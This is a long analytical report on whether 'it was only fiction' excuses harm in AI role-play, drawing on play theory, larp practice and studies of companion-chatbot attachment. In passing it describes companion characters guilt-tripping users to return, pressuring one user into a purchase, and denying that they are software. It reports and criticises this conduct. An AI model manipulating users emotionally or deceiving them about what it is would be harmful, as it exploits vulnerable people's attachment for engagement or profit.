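In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers at Yale to give electric shocks to a man whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The volunteers did not know that the shocks were fake and the man was an actor, and in one version 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams. The deception and distress made the experiment notorious, and researchers can no longer repeat it in that form. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the actor with an animated woman in virtual reality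 and told all their participants that she was not real.

Thirty-four participants each sat at a desk with a shock machine and read out words, and the woman, called the Learner, gave 20 wrong answers in 32 trials. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her throughout. She showed more and more discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward after the next-to-last shock. The other 11 saw her only for a few seconds at the start. After that her answers appeared as text, and she made no protests.

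All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see the Learner, 17 gave all 20 and six stopped early, one of them after nine shocks. When asked afterward, 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. The average heart rate of those who could see the Learner rose from about 70 beats a minute at rest to 74 early in the session and 78 at the end. In the text group it rose at first and then fell back. Sweating, measured by how well the skin conducts electricity, was similar in the two groups during the early shocks. Later, when the Learner was protesting, it was higher in the group that could see the Learner.

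The participants' behavior was perhaps more revealing. Near the end, the Learner failed to answer a question, and the rules required a shock. Participants in the text group waited a median of 7 seconds before calling the answer incorrect, while those who could see her waited 23 seconds, and eight of them read the question out again. One called "Hello? Hello?" and told the experimenter with apparent concern that the Learner wasn't answering. Two participants admitted stressing the correct word to help her. Everyone in the room knew that she was an animation and that none of this could do her any good. Some said later that they had kept going only by constantly reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

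The difference between the groups does not show that text is harmless, because the hidden Learner didn't protest, so the participants who had only text also had much less to be upset about. Slater and colleagues say they do not know what would have happened if she had objected in writing. The results also do not bear directly on typical chatbot use, since a human experimenter sat beside each participant and encouraged them to continue. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well, although this did not make a significant difference in the analysis.

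The experiment does show that the body can respond to a victim the person knows is fictional as it might to a real one, though less intensely. That is a small failure of containment. But a racing heart is not a lasting injury, and the researchers took care to prevent one. Participants had consented and could leave at any moment without giving a reason, and at the end the Learner reappeared to tell them that she was fine. If a participant still went home a little shaken, that was excusable.

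### Novels, games and chatbots

Voinea, Register and colleagues, who side with the fictionalists about what chatbots are, apply the dispute to AI. One of their examples is Ayrin, a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo. "I don't actually believe he's real," she said, "but the effects that he has on my life are real." This is the case against containment, and she makes it knowing what Leo is. She would learn nothing new from Character.AI's on-screen notice that everything its characters say is made up, which the paper also cites.

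Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with two older kinds of fiction on four dimensions to find out who is responsible when such effects are bad.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete during writing, almost none after publication | Developer sets the rules and can update them, but players find ways around them | Company sets the personality and limits and can change them later, but does not write each reply |
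| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed, partly responsive | Changes with each exchange |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the rules | Helps to create the story |
| Place in daily life | Separate sittings with natural stopping points | Varies, though most games have clear ways in and out | Open at any hour, even during work or dinner |

The last row bears most directly on the magic circle. A novel has chapters, and a reader who closes it has a chance to come out of its mood, but a chatbot conversation has no set ending. It also looks almost exactly like a conversation with a friend, since both happen in the same kind of messaging window on the same phone. Some of the contrasts are less sharp in practice, as the paper acknowledges for online games like World of Warcraft, which continue while the player is away.

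As the first row shows, a novelist chooses every word, while a chatbot company shares the writing with millions of users and cannot know what any character will say next. Voinea and colleagues argue that this does not make the company less responsible for the result, because control over the words matters less than the power to act once trouble appears. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, but he could not change the copies that people had already bought. By contrast, when Replika's chatbots were sexually harassing users, the company updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

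The argument rests on an ordinary duty of care. People should avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm, if they can prevent that harm. Novelists can usually do little to foresee or prevent harm once a book is out. Game developers can do more. Riot Games, for example, analyzed the behavior of League of Legends players to find patterns of abuse and intervene. Chatbot companies have even more responsibility because they can examine individual conversations as they happen and change the software at any time.

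The argument does not depend only on monitoring, so an operator can't fully answer it by saying that it doesn't read conversations and could not have known. A company that builds affectionate characters can predict that some users will become attached to a character that cannot return the attachment, even if it can't predict which users. Voinea and colleagues accept that other harms are impossible to foresee and that monitoring software is bad at sarcasm and idiom, and they do not require an operator to prevent everything.

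They also accuse companies of designing chatbots to weaken the user's sense of where the fiction ends. A character remembers the user's life, flatters, imitates concern and may say "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". The paper calls the result "leaky" fiction, an image borrowed from Juul's work. If one player shoots another in a game, the shooting is fictional but the point it scores is real. The leak is more personal with a chatbot, because the character only fictionally misses the user, but the user may feel real guilt and come back.

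The authors write that this leakiness is "presumably not accidental", because companies earn more when users stay. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is inferred from incentives, and the same features have innocent uses. Memory lets the ship's cook mention last week's storm, and fans go to Character.AI for a hero who answers them personally. A character that forgot everything and showed no warmth would leak less but make much worse fiction. The charge is stronger against particular uses of these features, such as a plea timed to bring back a user who has stayed away, than against memory or affection in general.

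Their argument also leaves open the hardest factual question, which is whether the conversations contributed to the harm. One case they cite is the death of a Belgian man whom a chatbot had allegedly encouraged to take his own life. Foreseeability and control help to decide who is responsible if the conversations contributed to a death, but someone still has to show in each case that the conversations did contribute.

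### What is left of the excuse

Most of the evidence against separate play concerns only whether the effects of play stay inside the game. Kofgood's crowd, the 22-hour weeks and the pounding hearts all show that games and ordinary life affect each other, but a defender of play can accept this and still say that nobody did wrong. People excuse a boxer for breaking an opponent's nose, for example, even though the injury lasts after the match.

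Consalvo's conclusion somewhat weakens the excuse that "it was a game". If ordinary rules apply in games alongside the games' own rules, the excuse cannot cancel every ordinary rule at once. But the fact that it was a game can still change what the ordinary rules require, as in Juul's Ludo example, so each act needs to be examined separately.

Voinea and colleagues argue against the excuse itself, but their two conditions, that the harm was foreseeable and preventable, are not quite enough to defeat it. A boxing promoter can foresee broken noses and could prevent them all by cancelling the fight. We don't usually blame the promoter, because the boxers knew what they were agreeing to and the promoter took reasonable care. Voinea and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they describe the duty to avoid foreseeable harm as one that other considerations can outweigh, and they would weigh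 the remaining risk against the benefits.

In AI role-play, then, a great deal depends on what the user agreed to, which is why the charge of leaky design matters. Consent to a fiction covers less if the software keeps making it harder to treat the fiction as one. A man who asks for a ghost story and sleeps badly has got roughly what he asked for. That is harder to say of a woman who agreed to a love story and, whenever she takes an evening off, gets a message from her lover saying how much he has missed her. She may know that he doesn't exist, but she didn't necessarily agree to let the company use him to bring her back to the app.

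## The view that play is separate only while the players keep it so

If the excuse depends on what a player agreed to, somebody has to work out what that was, and players rarely write it down. The American law professor Joshua Fairfield proposed that courts could do this for online worlds much as they do for sport. In his 2009 article *The Magic Circle*, he argues that an act in a virtual world creates legal liability if it exceeds the scope of other players' consent. On this view, the law applies inside the game, but players and operators have some influence over how it applies, because their agreements and customs help determine which acts go too far.

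Fairfield denies that there is a "real" world to contrast with "virtual" ones. Fairfield's earlier *Anti-social Contracts* (2008) helps to explain why. It argues that people can own land in an online world even though the land is only an entry in a database. Ordinary property has no visible line dividing one person's land from another's either. A boundary between two gardens exists because people agree to respect it, and they can make the same kind of agreement on a server.

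This argument rejects the distinction between real and virtual but keeps the one between real and fictional. Promises, debts and insults can be real in any medium, but frostbite is real only when it happens to a physical body.

Hickman and Hickman (2012), in *The Myth of the Magic Circle*, report that simple tests for telling protected play from other online activity have all run into too many exceptions. Such a test may matter little, as their comparison with recess shows. Children at recess trip, push each other too hard and sometimes need a doctor, yet hardly anyone wants the government to write the rules of tag, even though the injuries are real.

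### Tackles, high sticks and honest fraud

Tackling someone on the street would be battery, but a football player who tackles an opponent is not liable, because the opponent consented to tackles by playing. But as Fairfield points out, the written rules do not fully determine what a player consents to. He describes hockey as a sport whose written rules have no place for fighting, although each team has a designated fighter and the penalties are light. The players' shared expectations, more than any document, distinguish these fights from hitting someone with a raised stick, which can lead to liability.

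Fairfield's example from online games is EVE Online, a science-fiction world of piracy and corporate swindles. Its lead designer told a conference in 2005 that "fraud is fun". A player who loses a fortune to a con artist there has no more reason to complain than a poker player who falls for a bluff. In a world where players don't accept fraud as part of the game, the same trick might well be grounds for a lawsuit, as a tackle would be in baseball.

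The rule easily covers Mr. Bungle's attack at LambdaMOO, but it works less well where customs are new or the players disagree about them. It can also be unfair to newcomers. A professional hockey player has known about the fighting since childhood, but someone new to a game may not know that the regulars consider vicious insults part of the fun. If a court infers her consent from the regulars' habits, it may find that she agreed to something she had never heard of.

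### Three borders

Stenros separates three things that people often conflate when they discuss the boundary of play. The psychological bubble (Apter's protective frame) is one person's sense of being safe and playful. The social contract is the players' agreement, made in words or by signals, and he uses the term "magic circle" only for this. The arena is a place, a time or a product that a culture recognizes as meant for play, such as a tennis court, April Fools' Day or a boxed game.

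Any of these can be missing while the others remain. A professional in a tennis final may not feel playful, but she still has an agreement with her opponent and a court to play on. Children who start a game on a street have an agreement but no arena. Someone who secretly treats a conversation as a game, while everyone else takes it seriously, has only the bubble. The theatre scholar Richard Schechner calls this dark play. An empty tennis court is still an arena, though nobody is there to feel playful or agree to anything.

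A role-play app is an arena, a place marked out for stories by its name, its advertising and its notice that the characters are made up. If a user stops playing and starts to write about his own life, those markers stay the same. An operator who answers a complaint by pointing to the notice shows that the arena was there, but not that the user was still playing. Stenros writes that the magic circle "does not travel with a game product", because the people present have to produce it each time.

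### Goffman's membrane

In 1961 the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose later idea of frames Consalvo borrowed, compared the boundary people keep up around a social encounter to a membrane, which lets some things through and changes them on the way. Stenros describes two sets of rules that determine what gets through. Rules of irrelevance keep things out, so chess players ignore whether the pieces are gold or cardboard. Transformation rules let things in under another form, as when the oldest person at the table takes the first turn. Too much pressure from outside can still break up the game.

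Goffman also noticed that players keep up a second conversation alongside the game. A bowler who makes a bad shot turns to his friends and pulls a face to show that he usually does better. This doesn't affect the score, but it is part of the gathering around the game, where people can also see that somebody is bored, angry or close to tears. In typed role-play, the user can't communicate through facial expressions. She types both her lines for the story and her remarks about it in the same box, and the two can look very similar.

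Goffman's later work distinguishes two ways of giving an activity a new meaning. In keying, everyone involved knows about the change, as with a stage fight. In a fabrication, some people deliberately mislead others about what is going on, as in a confidence trick. Deterding (2009), in *The Game Frame*, uses this work to explain how the magic circle functions. Players keep a game going by attending to the same things and by giving cues, which Goffman calls brackets, that mark where it starts and ends. The theory also explains how a game can fail, since people can misread or fake these cues.

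Goffman's distinction between keying and fabrication matters for characters prompted never to admit that they are software. If the user knows the character is software and enjoys the pretence, the denial is keying. If she has begun to wonder and asks in earnest, the same denial may deceive her. Whether that is a fabrication in Goffman's sense depends on what the persona's author or the operator intended, and they may have wanted only to stop the character from spoiling the story.

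### How live role-players look after a frame

People who act out characters in person, in live role-play (larp), have had to turn these ideas into habits. They agree on limits beforehand and may choose a safe word that stops the scene and that nobody could mistake for dialogue. They step out of character when something seems wrong, and afterward they hold a debriefing to talk about what happened and how everyone is.

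Montola's *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing* (2010) examined such habits in extreme cases by interviewing 15 people who had played one of two deliberately distressing games. Ten had played a short scenario about a gang rape, in which the players narrate the assault without touching. Wrigstad designed it partly to comment on how hard it is to convict the perpetrators in Sweden. The other five had played *The Journey*, a three-hour game about four people in a ruined world who gradually lose or betray each other.

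Everyone must read the whole booklet for Wrigstad's scenario before starting, so they know what will happen and by what rules. One group asked Wrigstad to run it, but they talked for two hours about the subject and their own experiences and never played. He would not push them to play because he thought that would be unethical, and he considered the evening probably the game's most successful run.

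*The Journey* reveals its content only as it goes along. One character, The Man, is powerless to protect his family. One player in this role walked out early, and the game master took over. Another stayed to the end, although he cried a lot and had to take breaks to steady his breathing. He said he had forced himself to stay, possibly out of respect for the others, and that he still had bad feelings about the game. He also remained somewhat afraid of the person who had played his tormentor. His group had held no debriefing, for practical reasons.

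One man's experience is not enough to show that the lack of warning and the missing debriefing were to blame, and Montola leaves the cause to future research. No player of Wrigstad's scenario expressed regret, but they had chosen it knowing what it was, and most of the 15 had many years of experience. Montola says his sample is too small to support any conclusion about psychological safety. It may also lean toward good experiences, since someone who had been hurt by a similar game declined to be interviewed.

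The findings about stopping are more worrying. Montola calls safe words an unreliable safety valve, because players felt they owed each other an intense experience and some thought that quitting would feel worse than finishing. "It felt like all or nothing," one said. Players who watched each other for distress did not always stop either. In one session, the player in the victim's role saw that another player was struggling and used a rule to lengthen the scene, thinking it had not yet been horrible enough. The other player said later that he had "sincerely hated" the situation, though he bore no grudge.

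Debriefing seems to have mattered a great deal to the players who had it. One described a talk of 10 to 15 minutes right after the game and a second ten hours later, and called them the most important part. People who had played the attackers needed comfort too. One of them said that most of the care went to the victim's player, and that guilt made it hard to ask for any.

### Bleed and the alibi

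The designers of these games aim for bleed, the passage of feelings between player and character. Montola distinguishes bleed in, when a player's ordinary life affects the game, from bleed out, when the game affects the player. A player may feel what the character feels, such as fear, or something the character does not, such as guilt over the acts of a character who has no remorse. The effects can be physical. One player shook toward the end of the scene and was still shaking over lunch.

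Bleed can occur without a second human player. In *I'm in love with someone that doesn't exist!!* (2010), Waern studied blog posts and forum comments about Dragon Age, a single-player computer game that includes romances with its characters. She concludes that players sometimes share their character's emotions to some extent, much as live role-players do. Because she relied on comments that people chose to post, her study cannot show how often this happens.

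Bleed is also different from harm. Almost all of Montola's players valued the experience, and *The Asylum Seekers Larp* (Bjørkelo and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a positive kind of discomfort among people who played asylum seekers. But bleed also contributes to quarrels in role-playing groups, for instance when two people whose characters hate each other find it hard to be friendly afterward.

Play also gives people an alibi, a socially acceptable reason for doing what they would not otherwise do. In 1997 the Finnish role-player Toni Sihvonen described the understanding behind this alibi as a role-playing contract, under which nobody may draw conclusions about a player from what the character does. This lets a gentle person play a torturer. The contract depends on trust, and Sihvonen admitted that it never works completely.

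The alibi can cover real acts. In spin the bottle, people play for the chance of a real kiss. A harsher case is *Fat Man Down*, a role-playing game that casts the heaviest man present as someone whose obesity is destroying his life. The other players' improvised lines turn into personal attacks on him. The design is supposed to make this harder for the tormentors than for their target, but they are still talking to a real man about his real body. Under Fairfield's rule, the game protects them only to the extent that he agreed to hear such remarks.

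An operator can also use the alibi. A shop assistant who sobbed at customers until they bought a coat would soon be in trouble, but when the ship's cook pressures users the same way, the operator can say that this is how the character talks.

### When a frame is in working order

The law of consent, the theory of frames and the habits of role-players suggest six conditions for a fictional frame that works. The list is this report's own, and none of the writers above proposes all six.

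- The player knows that it is play. Otherwise, the others are deceiving the player, or at best talking at cross purposes.
- The player is able to consent. A child, or an adult in a crisis, may understand that something is a story and still be in no position to agree to what it involves.
- The player has agreed to its scope, and what happens stays within it.
- The player can stop, and the other side understands that the request is in earnest.
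- Somebody watches for real distress and responds to it, since people who are suffering do not always use a safe word.
- The player returns to ordinary life afterward, with help if the game was hard.

Knowledge, the ability to consent and an agreed scope mainly support the excuse. The chance to stop, the watching and the return mainly help contain the harm. None of these conditions guarantees safety. The man who hated prolonging the scene had read every rule, and people have also come through badly run games unharmed.

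The conditions matter more as play becomes more intense. Stenros mentions interviews in which committed gamers described playing for a few minutes while the pasta cooked. Nobody needs a debriefing after such a short session. The conditions matter more in a year of nightly conversation with an AI companion, partly because it may never reach an ending from which the user could return to ordinary life.

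### When there is only one player

Dana is the only human in her sea story, so it is not obvious who else could be party to her consent. The cook cannot be, because he does not exist. Theorists of play offer a partial answer. Stenros extends the magic circle to single-player games because society recognizes them as having special meaning, though he finds the idea more useful for play among several people. Deterding points out that, for Goffman, a frame does not require people to be in the same place. A person can carry it in memory, having learned from the surrounding culture what a game is.

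This explains how Dana can know by herself that she is playing, but not how she can have an agreement. The culture that taught her about stories can't be a party to one, because it can't notice that she is upset or be held to a promise. The other party has to be whoever controls what the software does when she objects, which is the operator. If another user wrote the cook, that user also shaped what Dana was getting into, but will normally never learn that she was there.

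Operators may reply that they do have an agreement with her, the terms of service she accepted when she signed up. Fairfield observes that in online worlds each player has a contract with the company but not with the other players, who are too numerous and change too often to negotiate with one another. A code of conduct may therefore forbid someone to torment her without giving her any way to enforce it. This best-known objection to such contracts has less force when a lone user deals with a character the operator made, because the contract is between the two parties involved. It still applies on services where users write characters for each other, because the author and the user may both have promised the operator to behave without promising each other anything.

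Even between the right parties, signed terms are weak evidence of what someone agreed to undergo. Fairfield's example is World of Warcraft, whose license banned all outside programs that interact with the game. The game was built to work with such programs, players could hardly manage the hardest parts without them, and the operator copied the best ones into its own interface. He concludes that courts should read the contract in light of what the community actually does, as one source of its rules among several. (They may also refuse to enforce parts of it, as one did with the contract for the online world Second Life.)

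Custom is harder to find when everybody plays alone. Hockey players watch each other play, but Dana has never seen how anyone else plays with the cook. She accepted the terms before there was any story, so her acceptance doesn't show whether she agreed to the cook's begging. Wrigstad could tell players exactly what was coming in his booklet because he had planned the scenes. Nobody can write such a booklet for a story that the software makes up as it goes along, so more of the negotiating has to happen during play. The character's description and opening message can settle some of it in advance. A user learns more about what she is agreeing to from "A cruel captain, no happy endings" than from several pages on liability.

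### The solitary reader

These requirements may seem far too demanding. Someone who reads a horror novel alone has negotiated nothing with the novelist, and nobody checks whether she is upset or talks it over with her afterwards. Since that is acceptable, a defender of AI role-play can ask why a private story with a chatbot should need more, especially when its user, unlike the reader, can change the plot.

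But reading meets most of the conditions without anyone arranging it. The cover labels the book a novel. Everyone gets the same text, so friends and reviewers can warn the reader about it. Closing the book always stops the story, and no character can call her back or note which page frightened her most. Nobody watches her for distress, but the book cannot respond to it by becoming more intense.

Role-players need more than this because other people act on them as they play. One of Montola's interviewees said that players interact with characters "in a way you don't when reading a story". The reply therefore depends on what the other side can do in response, and it doesn't apply just because someone feels strongly. Someone who falls in love with a character in Dragon Age may feel it as deeply as any chatbot user, but the game is closer to the novel because the studio wrote the romance in advance.

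A chatbot has no person behind each line, but it still builds on what the user writes. How well users keep in mind that the character is fictional, and whether the software can tell a sincere "stop" from a line of dialogue, are empirical questions. If the software can't tell, it can treat a user's real request to stop as part of the story, which is the problem safe words exist to prevent. She can still close the app, and for a short detective story that is probably all the protection she needs. Closing it helps less if she wants the story to continue without the part that hurts, or if she opens the app the next evening and the character is still angry with her for leaving.

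## Whether knowing a character is fictional protects the user

Dana lay awake over the ship's cook even though she never believed he existed. People who answer a complaint with "it was only fiction" often assume that users know the characters are fictional and that knowing this protects them. There is fairly good evidence that users know, but it is harder to test whether knowing protects them, partly because it would be unethical to convince half the people in a trial that their chatbot was human.

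### What users believe

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, 509 people discussed a policy with an unlabeled chatbot. When asked afterward whom they had talked to, 98% chose "AI chatbot", though nearly 30% also falsely remembered seeing a label. But it is easier to recognize a chatbot in a policy discussion than to keep in mind that it is one through a year of romantic messages.

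The kinds of characters people choose are another clue. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI chatbots in 2025 and examined 1,468 of the most popular, 1,000 chosen at random, and 2,078 Reddit posts. About 63% of the popular chatbots were written to have an intimate relationship with the user, 26% had an imbalance of power, and 8% involved the mafia or other organized crime. These elements are common in romance novels. Julia Kieserman, who led the work, says in NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* that the chatbots generally look more like fan fiction than a replacement for companionship.

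Someone who chooses a mafia boss as a husband presumably knows he is fictional. But the researchers read descriptions, not conversations, so they could not see what users came to believe after months of talking. The Reddit posts are mixed evidence on whether this knowledge protects users. One user rehearsed situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt. Another spent almost seven hours a day on the site, "thinking it was a magic cure", and ended up lonelier.

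Ma, Hirth and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, an analysis of 22,374 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum. Some users wrote explicitly that they knew the character was not real. (The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect privacy, so the wording quoted here is not exact.) One user's chatbot professed love and promised to find the user in the real world. The user wrote, "I know it's not real, but I kinda wish it was real," and called this upsetting. Another user had made a chatbot of a girlfriend who had died, knew that it was not her, and took comfort in being able to pretend. Both users fit the fictionalist account of chatbots almost perfectly, but for the first, knowing that the character was not real was part of what hurt.

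Ma and colleagues put about 20% of the posts under emotional attachment, but this figure is very rough. A language model sorted the posts, and in a check of 400, it labeled 74 as showing emotional outcomes, while the researchers labeled only 33. People who post on a fan forum may also be more involved than other users. The posts do show that other users have had experiences like that of Ayrin, who called her ChatGPT boyfriend unreal but his effects on her life real.

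People's beliefs about an AI can also change as they use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a language model's inner workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user.

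At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version rated AI about 11 points higher out of 100 for seeming conscious than people who had talked to a cold one, and about 5 points higher for actually being conscious. A single conversation had no measurable effect on the second rating, and most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. But the experiment supports the charge that a chatbot's design can weaken a user's sense of where the fiction ends, so an operator can't simply rely on what its users knew when they signed up.

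### How many people this concerns

In the newest survey of American teenagers, Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 13- to 17-year-olds in September and October 2025 and found that 47% had used chatbots for fun or entertainment, 16% for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. According to Pew figures in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 9% of teenagers had used Character.AI. In late October 2025, the company announced that it intended to bar users under 18.

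Common Sense Media's estimate is much higher, with 52% of teenagers using AI companions at least a few times a month. The estimates presumably differ because the two organizations asked about different things. A teenager who jokes with an AI pirate character may count as a companion user in one survey and as someone having fun in the other.

In February 2026, 4% of American adults surveyed used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support. Kirk and colleagues asked a broader question before their trial, and a third of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Most of them had used general assistants such as ChatGPT,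 which do not present the conversation as fiction.

### Trials in which everybody knew

Participants in a randomized trial of a chatbot are normally told what they will be talking to. If they come to harm, knowing was not enough to prevent it, although the trial can't show whether people who didn't know would have fared worse.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants finished slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, the researchers warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

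Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialized less. They also scored higher for compulsive use and for emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot. This is the trial's most worrying result but not its best evidence, because participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. The trial did assign topics at random. People told to discuss personal matters finished a little lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the chatbot.

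Fang and colleagues also asked participants how they saw the chatbot. Those who saw it as a friend socialized less and depended on it more, while those who felt empathy for it were less lonely. This suggests that treating a chatbot as somebody is not always harmful. But participants answered these questions at the end of the study, so we can't tell whether the perceptions came before the outcomes.

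Kirk and colleagues could say more about causes, since they controlled how warm the AI was. At first, a warm AI was more engaging than a cold one by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Attachment, however, grew over the month. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and these ratings rose faster with a warm AI. People who had talked to a warm AI were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. On the last day everyone could stay to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time, and 44% did.

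Over time, 23% of participants wanted the AI more but enjoyed it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of dependency and estimate that a warm AI produces one more such case for every 23 users than a cold one does, or one more for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters. These are patterns in four weeks of ratings, not diagnoses, and the AI's warmth had no measurable effect on participants' depression or loneliness. A warm AI improved their mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month and brought no lasting benefit.

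In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. The chatbot also does not seem to have been especially hard to give up. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

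In the Replika group, people who attributed more humanlike qualities to the chatbot, including consciousness, were more likely to report that it had improved their relationships with family and friends. If remembering that a character is unreal protects people, these users should have been worse off. Their reports may be wishful thinking, because a separate questionnaire about their social lives showed no such link, but neither result is evidence that they were harmed.

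### A year of ordinary use

Ten minutes a day for three or four weeks is light use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the 1,182 had already used the site for at least three months. When asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few words, participants most often gave answers of two kinds, "supportive companion" and "tool, assistant, and system", each given by roughly 40% of those still using chatbots at the end. Only about 4% described a romantic or intimate partner.

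People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who did reported lower well-being, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier well-being. The effects were small. They were mainly explained by heavier users seeing other people less in person, which was associated with feeling worse.

Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. That is plausible, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with well-being and current chatbot use. Someone who became unhappy after their friends moved away, and turned to Character.AI for that reason, would look the same in the data. Nearly 63% of the original participants also dropped out. Heavy users were less likely to return, and unhappy people more likely. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but that can't replace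 the missing answers.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries to test whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or loneliness precedes chatbot use. Each person answered four surveys over the year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. Chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader, steadier measure of social connection, but feeling less connected did predict more chatbot use later. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is safer to rely on than their finding that chatbot use predicts isolation.

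*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026), by contrast, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. This need not contradict the year-long surveys, because a conversation can make someone feel less alone that evening even if a year of such evenings leaves him with fewer friends. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a similar difference between short-term and long-term effects in research that combined social-media data with interviews. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, said that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

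Individual accounts of benefit should be taken as seriously as accounts of harm. Ma and colleagues quote a user who worked through trauma with Character.AI while also seeing a therapist, and another who tried out male pronouns with the chatbots and realized that he was trans. The fiction let these users try something safely and learn about themselves, and the benefits seem to have lasted beyond the role-play. Anyone who defends role-play by claiming that its effects stay within the story would have to deny these benefits as well as the harms.

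### What knowledge can prevent

Some harms occur only if the user believes the character is real. A user who thinks her companion is waiting for her in another city may buy a plane ticket, but she won't if she knows he is software. Knowing this can also help in smaller ways, for instance by leading her to check his medical advice.

Other harms do not depend on what the user believes. If Dana spends every evening role-playing with the cook, she isn't spending those evenings with her friends, even if she fully understands that there is no ship. If Zhang and colleagues are right about displacement, the main harm they found is of this kind. Lost sleep and missed schoolwork are also harms of this kind. One forum user in Ma and colleagues' study was failing at school after using Character.AI in class, and nothing in the account suggests that the user was confused about what the characters were.

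Attachment is a harder case. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, explain it with another of Gendler's ideas, "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person consciously believes. A user may know that a character has no feelings and still respond as if it did. Muldoon and Parke add that an operator can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Their article is a theoretical argument about adult users and does not measure how often this happens. But alief fits the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who stayed to say goodbye to a language model.

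Users can also grieve for something they never mistook for a person. One member of the Character.AI forum wrote of "sobbing" because a favorite chatbot's creator had deleted it, and every story the user had made with it was gone. The stories were fictional, but the user had really made them and, being lonely, had relied on them.

The best-known case of such loss came in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play and some users wrote online that they were grieving for a companion who had become a stranger overnight. They did not need to believe that the companion was human to grieve. They had lost a familiar voice and a daily habit, which the company had taken away without asking them. Such posts come from the people who were most upset, so we can't tell from them how many users were harmed or for how long. The change presumably also helped users who had complained of unwanted sexual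 messages. Still, the case shows that an operator can hurt attached users by abruptly making a companion safer.

Before the change, *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) had already reported mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika. Fang and colleagues, summarizing earlier research on the app, write that such dependence often involves seeing the chatbot as having needs that the user must attend to. Dana bought the coat because she felt this way about the cook. She could feel it without believing the cook was real, as theatergoers can want to warn a character they know is fictional. Unlike them, she got replies from the character and was charged money.

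### Reminders

In a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University dispute the idea that reminding users what a character is will protect them. Laestadius told The Independent that although it seems intuitive that reminders would prevent attachment, "the evidence does not currently support" the idea.

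They first argue that people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human. It will not judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) similarly observes that users need not worry about annoying a chatbot by coming back too often. For these users, a reminder that the chatbot is an AI repeats the reason they felt safe, and may encourage them to reveal more. The two researchers worry, according to the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM, that the law does not protect such disclosures as it protects what people tell a doctor or a lawyer.

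Users who turned to a companion out of loneliness and are already attached to it may feel worse if told, during a painful conversation, that nobody is there. In University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, researchers also warn that a reminder could drive suicidal thoughts in the most extreme cases. They cite one young person's death in connection with this risk, but a single case can't show what a reminder would have done. They expect reminders to be less dangerous in less emotional conversations.

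A reminder that a character is fictional can be useless because the user already knows it, and still be harmful because it draws their attention to a fact that upsets them. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but it can still hurt her to hear it at dinner. The forum user who wished the character were real seems to have been in a similar position.

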